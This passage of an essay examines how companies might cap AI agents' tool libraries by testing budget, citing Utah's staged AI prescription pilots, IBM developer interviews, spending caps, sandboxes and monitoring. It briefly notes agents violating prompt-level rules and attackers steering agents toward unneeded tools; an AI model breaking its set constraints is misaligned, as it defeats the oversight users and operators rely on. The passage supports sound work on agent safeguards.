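The company could keep all 200 items but split them into ten groups that are never available together, which leaves 1,900 pairs to test. The agent could then no longer complete tasks that cross groups, such as finding a contract with one group's file search and sending it with another's email tool. The company should use its logs to group items that people use together, because with random groups only about one in ten tasks that need two items would still work. For tasks that still cross groups, users could carry the result from one group to the next themselves, which also gives them a chance to check it.

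A narrower rule forbids particular pairs of tools or skills. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers about the risks of their agents. One said that an agent would never combine a confidential sales database with Google Search, because the company had not approved Google Search to receive the data. Users lose little if the list of forbidden pairs is short and accurate. If the company blocked every pair that a scanner such as SkillReact flags, users could lose more than a fifth of all pairs, mostly because of false alarms.

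Self-driving cars are a familiar example of a limit on tasks and settings. Their developers specify the roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which a system may drive itself. These conditions are called its operational design domain. A company that operates only on dry city streets doesn't need evidence about how its cars handle snow until it wants to drive them in those conditions.

An agent could have a similar domain. If the company in the earlier payments example let its agent pay only domestic invoices, users could not use it for foreign invoices or refunds, which make up 10% of payments but 45% of the expected failures.

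The boundary is harder to enforce for an agent than for a car, because a request such as "settle up with Marta" could mean an invoice or a refund. Instructions in the prompt may not be enough. One developer told Lee and colleagues that agents can violate their rules, so the constraints are "not really constraints". The company should put the limit in the payment tool's code, which can reject every payment in a foreign currency or to an unknown account. Ordinary software tests can check that code without using the evaluation budget.

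### Permissions that widen with evidence

Utah is trying the fifth kind of limit with AI systems that prescribe medicine. In October, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported, the state approved a system from the company Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the three stages:

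| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

Accounts of the later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in stage two and a weekly sample in stage three. To move up a stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

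The pilot also limits the system's tasks. The system treats only adults, prescribes only topical treatments such as creams, does not handle severe acne, and chooses from treatment plans approved in advance. The state's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), lets Nolla use its exemption only for services in its written proposal. All parties must sign any change to that proposal.

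These conditions would probably stop a poor system but not a slightly unreliable one. A system whose prescriptions physicians would agree with 90% of the time in the long run has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100 in the first stage. At 93%, the chance is 29%. A system at 96%, roughly the rate that Nolla reports from earlier cases, would miss the target about 21% of the time. If none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which Nolla chose partly because the risk is low, but at that rate an agent that makes 1,000 payments a day would make about six serious errors a day.

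An older Utah pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, comes closer to requiring evidence for each item. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can renew that class on its own, and they then check about 10% at random. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* instead describes a threshold of 250 patients reviewed live and the next 1,000 afterwards. If Dinsmore's version is right, Doctronic cannot use a good record with one class of drug to skip the checks on another.

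Staged permission did not satisfy the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which complained in a letter of 20 April that it had learned of the agreement too late. TechTarget reports that the board asked the state to suspend the pilot because even a renewal requires clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, which answers the objection only for the first stage.

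In an update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the pilot was still in that stage. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Utah may turn this approach into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft, posted on 24 November, that sorts clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. The draft defines a meaningful review as one in which a licensed provider evaluates the output for a specific patient before it reaches that patient. The later reviews in the acne pilot would not qualify, because the patient already has the prescription by then.

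Suppose the company with 200 items adopted Doctronic's threshold of 250 reviews for each of the 50 items that can change something. People would have to review 12,500 real actions, which would take about 417 hours at two minutes each. This uses no test runs, and users would keep every function but wait longer for some actions. But a tool that the agent uses once a week would take nearly five years to reach 250 reviews. A new model also makes earlier reviews less relevant. If each of the company's four upgrades a year sent every item back to the first stage, the reviews would take about 1,670 hours a year, close to a full-time job.

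### The argument for a limit

None of these rules limits the size of a library according to its developer's testing budget. Huo and colleagues do not propose such a limit either, although their checklist for deploying agents covers acceptance criteria, human review and rollback. The case for this limit has to rely on results that researchers published for other purposes.

Part of the case for limiting deployment is that removing items reduces the number of combinations even faster. If the company cut its library from 200 items to 100, the number of possible pairs would fall by about three quarters, from 19,900 to 4,950. A smaller library also removes problems that nobody thought of, which a risk ranking would miss because it can direct tests only to pairs that somebody suspects.

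Test results also expire when the model changes. Retesting about 258 items would use the whole budget, so if the library grew past that size, some items would have to be used with test results only from an older model. Unlike a one-time gate, a limit on the whole library can prevent this.

A limit would also give product teams a reason to pay for tests. Of the 35 developers in the IBM study, 22 described safeguards as an added engineering cost, ten said they competed with business priorities, and nine had postponed them for lack of time. If a team had to test a feature before releasing it, testing would become part of the feature's cost. Under the standard above, each additional reversible item needs 300 runs, which cost $27 at the lower of the two prices used earlier and $1,356 at the higher.

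A limit would also make responsibility clearer. Fifteen of the developers described risks in components that other teams had built or that they considered outside their own job. With a limit, whoever enables an item would have to show that somebody has tested it.

### What a limit would cost

Some untested tools add little risk. Suppose users call a read-only tool ten times a month, it is wrong 5% of the time, and each wrong answer costs $20. The expected loss is $10 a month, while 30 test runs at the higher price cost about $136. Removing the tool would probably hurt users more than its errors do. Risk-based testing supports this objection to limiting deployment, and a sensible standard would require little evidence for such tools.

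However, low use is a poor reason to exempt a tool that can do serious damage, because an agent may use it when other tools fail. An attacker may also try to steer an agent towards a tool that its users never need.

Twelve of the IBM developers described a trade-off between safeguards and the agent's performance, and one said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent is. If a limit removes a tool that people need, they may connect one that nobody has checked. Suppose the removed tool would fail in 1% of uses and the unchecked substitute fails in 5%. If the failures are equally harmful, the limit causes more harm than it prevents once more than one in five users switch.

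The company would have to find out from its own users how many would switch to outside tools if the agent lacked one they wanted. It can make switching less attractive by offering a supervised version of the missing tool. It can also control which outside tools may reach its accounts and files.

Developers could get around a limit on the number of tools without making anything safer. OpenAI reasonably advises them to combine functions that an agent always calls in sequence, but a company could also merge 40 calendar functions into one tool with 40 options and count it as one. Developers could also get around a limit based on the number of test runs by repeating one easy invoice test 50 times, which takes much less work than writing 50 different tests.

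The rule should therefore count the actions an agent can take, and the standard should require varied tasks that the tool's author has not seen, as in Chettupalli and Dingari's gate. Such tests cost more, and a developer that sets its own standard can still set a low one. Publishing the evidence would at least let customers judge it. Microsoft recommends that MCP server developers list the models, agents and software they tested with, plus sample tasks and known incompatibilities.

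Falling prices are a good argument against a fixed limit on the number of items, but a weaker one against a limit tied to the budget, which loosens as runs get cheaper. At $0.09 a run, the 46,500 runs in the example cost $4,185, so a company whose agent uses a model that cheap could probably afford to enable everything. At $4.52 a run, they cost about $210,000.

Preparing the test tasks may cost more than running them. If a payment tool needs 3,000 different tasks and each takes half an hour to review, the reviews alone take 1,500 hours. Cheaper runs also help less when a company tests combinations. If the price of a run falls to a tenth, a company that tests every pair of tools and skills can include only about three times as many on the same budget, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items.

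### Safeguards in place of tests

Developers can also make failures less harmful instead of testing until they are rare. Huo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which of an agent's decisions need human review before they take effect, which need it afterwards, and which need none. They also recommend providing a way to undo mistakes. Some of the IBM developers already use such safeguards. One team's agent asks for confirmation before it runs a delete function, and another team makes sure that "whatever the agent does can be undone".

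Confirmation can replace most of the 3,000 clean runs that a payment tool would need. Suppose that a person approves each payment. If 300 clean runs show that the agent's error rate is below 1%, and the person catches all of 30 deliberate errors, which suggests a miss rate below 10%, then fewer than 0.1% of payments should go wrong. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90%.)

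The calculation is valid only if the deliberate errors resemble the agent's own mistakes and the person is as careful on an ordinary day as during the test. Approving 1,000 payments a day at 30 seconds each would also take more than eight hours.

Limits in code need less attention from people. If code caps the payment tool's total payments at $1,000 a day, a faulty agent can't spend more than that before someone has a chance to notice. A sandbox, which confines the agent to a restricted computer or a copy of the data, similarly protects against bad edits, because a person can inspect the copy before replacing the original. It is less useful for emails and payments, which have to reach someone outside the sandbox.

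A staged release lets the company learn from real use while few people are exposed. But if the agent handles 1% of the company's 1,000 daily payments, collecting 3,000 results takes 300 days. At 10%, it takes 30 days. If the error rate is 0.1%, about three of those payments will go wrong for real customers.

Monitoring can help people notice problems sooner. Huo and colleagues suggest automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* describes programs that check an agent's output while it works. They use a language model to compare each cited claim in a research report with its source. The demonstration uses a fixed collection of documents, so every claim has a passage to check it against. A program could check a payment this way only if the company had the matching invoice on file.

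Safeguards need testing too. Lee and colleagues found that developers lacked reliable ways to tell whether their safeguards worked, and that many safeguards worked by making the agent less autonomous. Conventional tests are enough for a spending limit, but a language model that checks another model's work has to be tested over repeated runs. Monitoring helps little when the harm is immediate and permanent, because nobody can recall a private file after the agent has sent it to a stranger. For actions like that, the company has to test to its standard, require approval or leave the action switched off.
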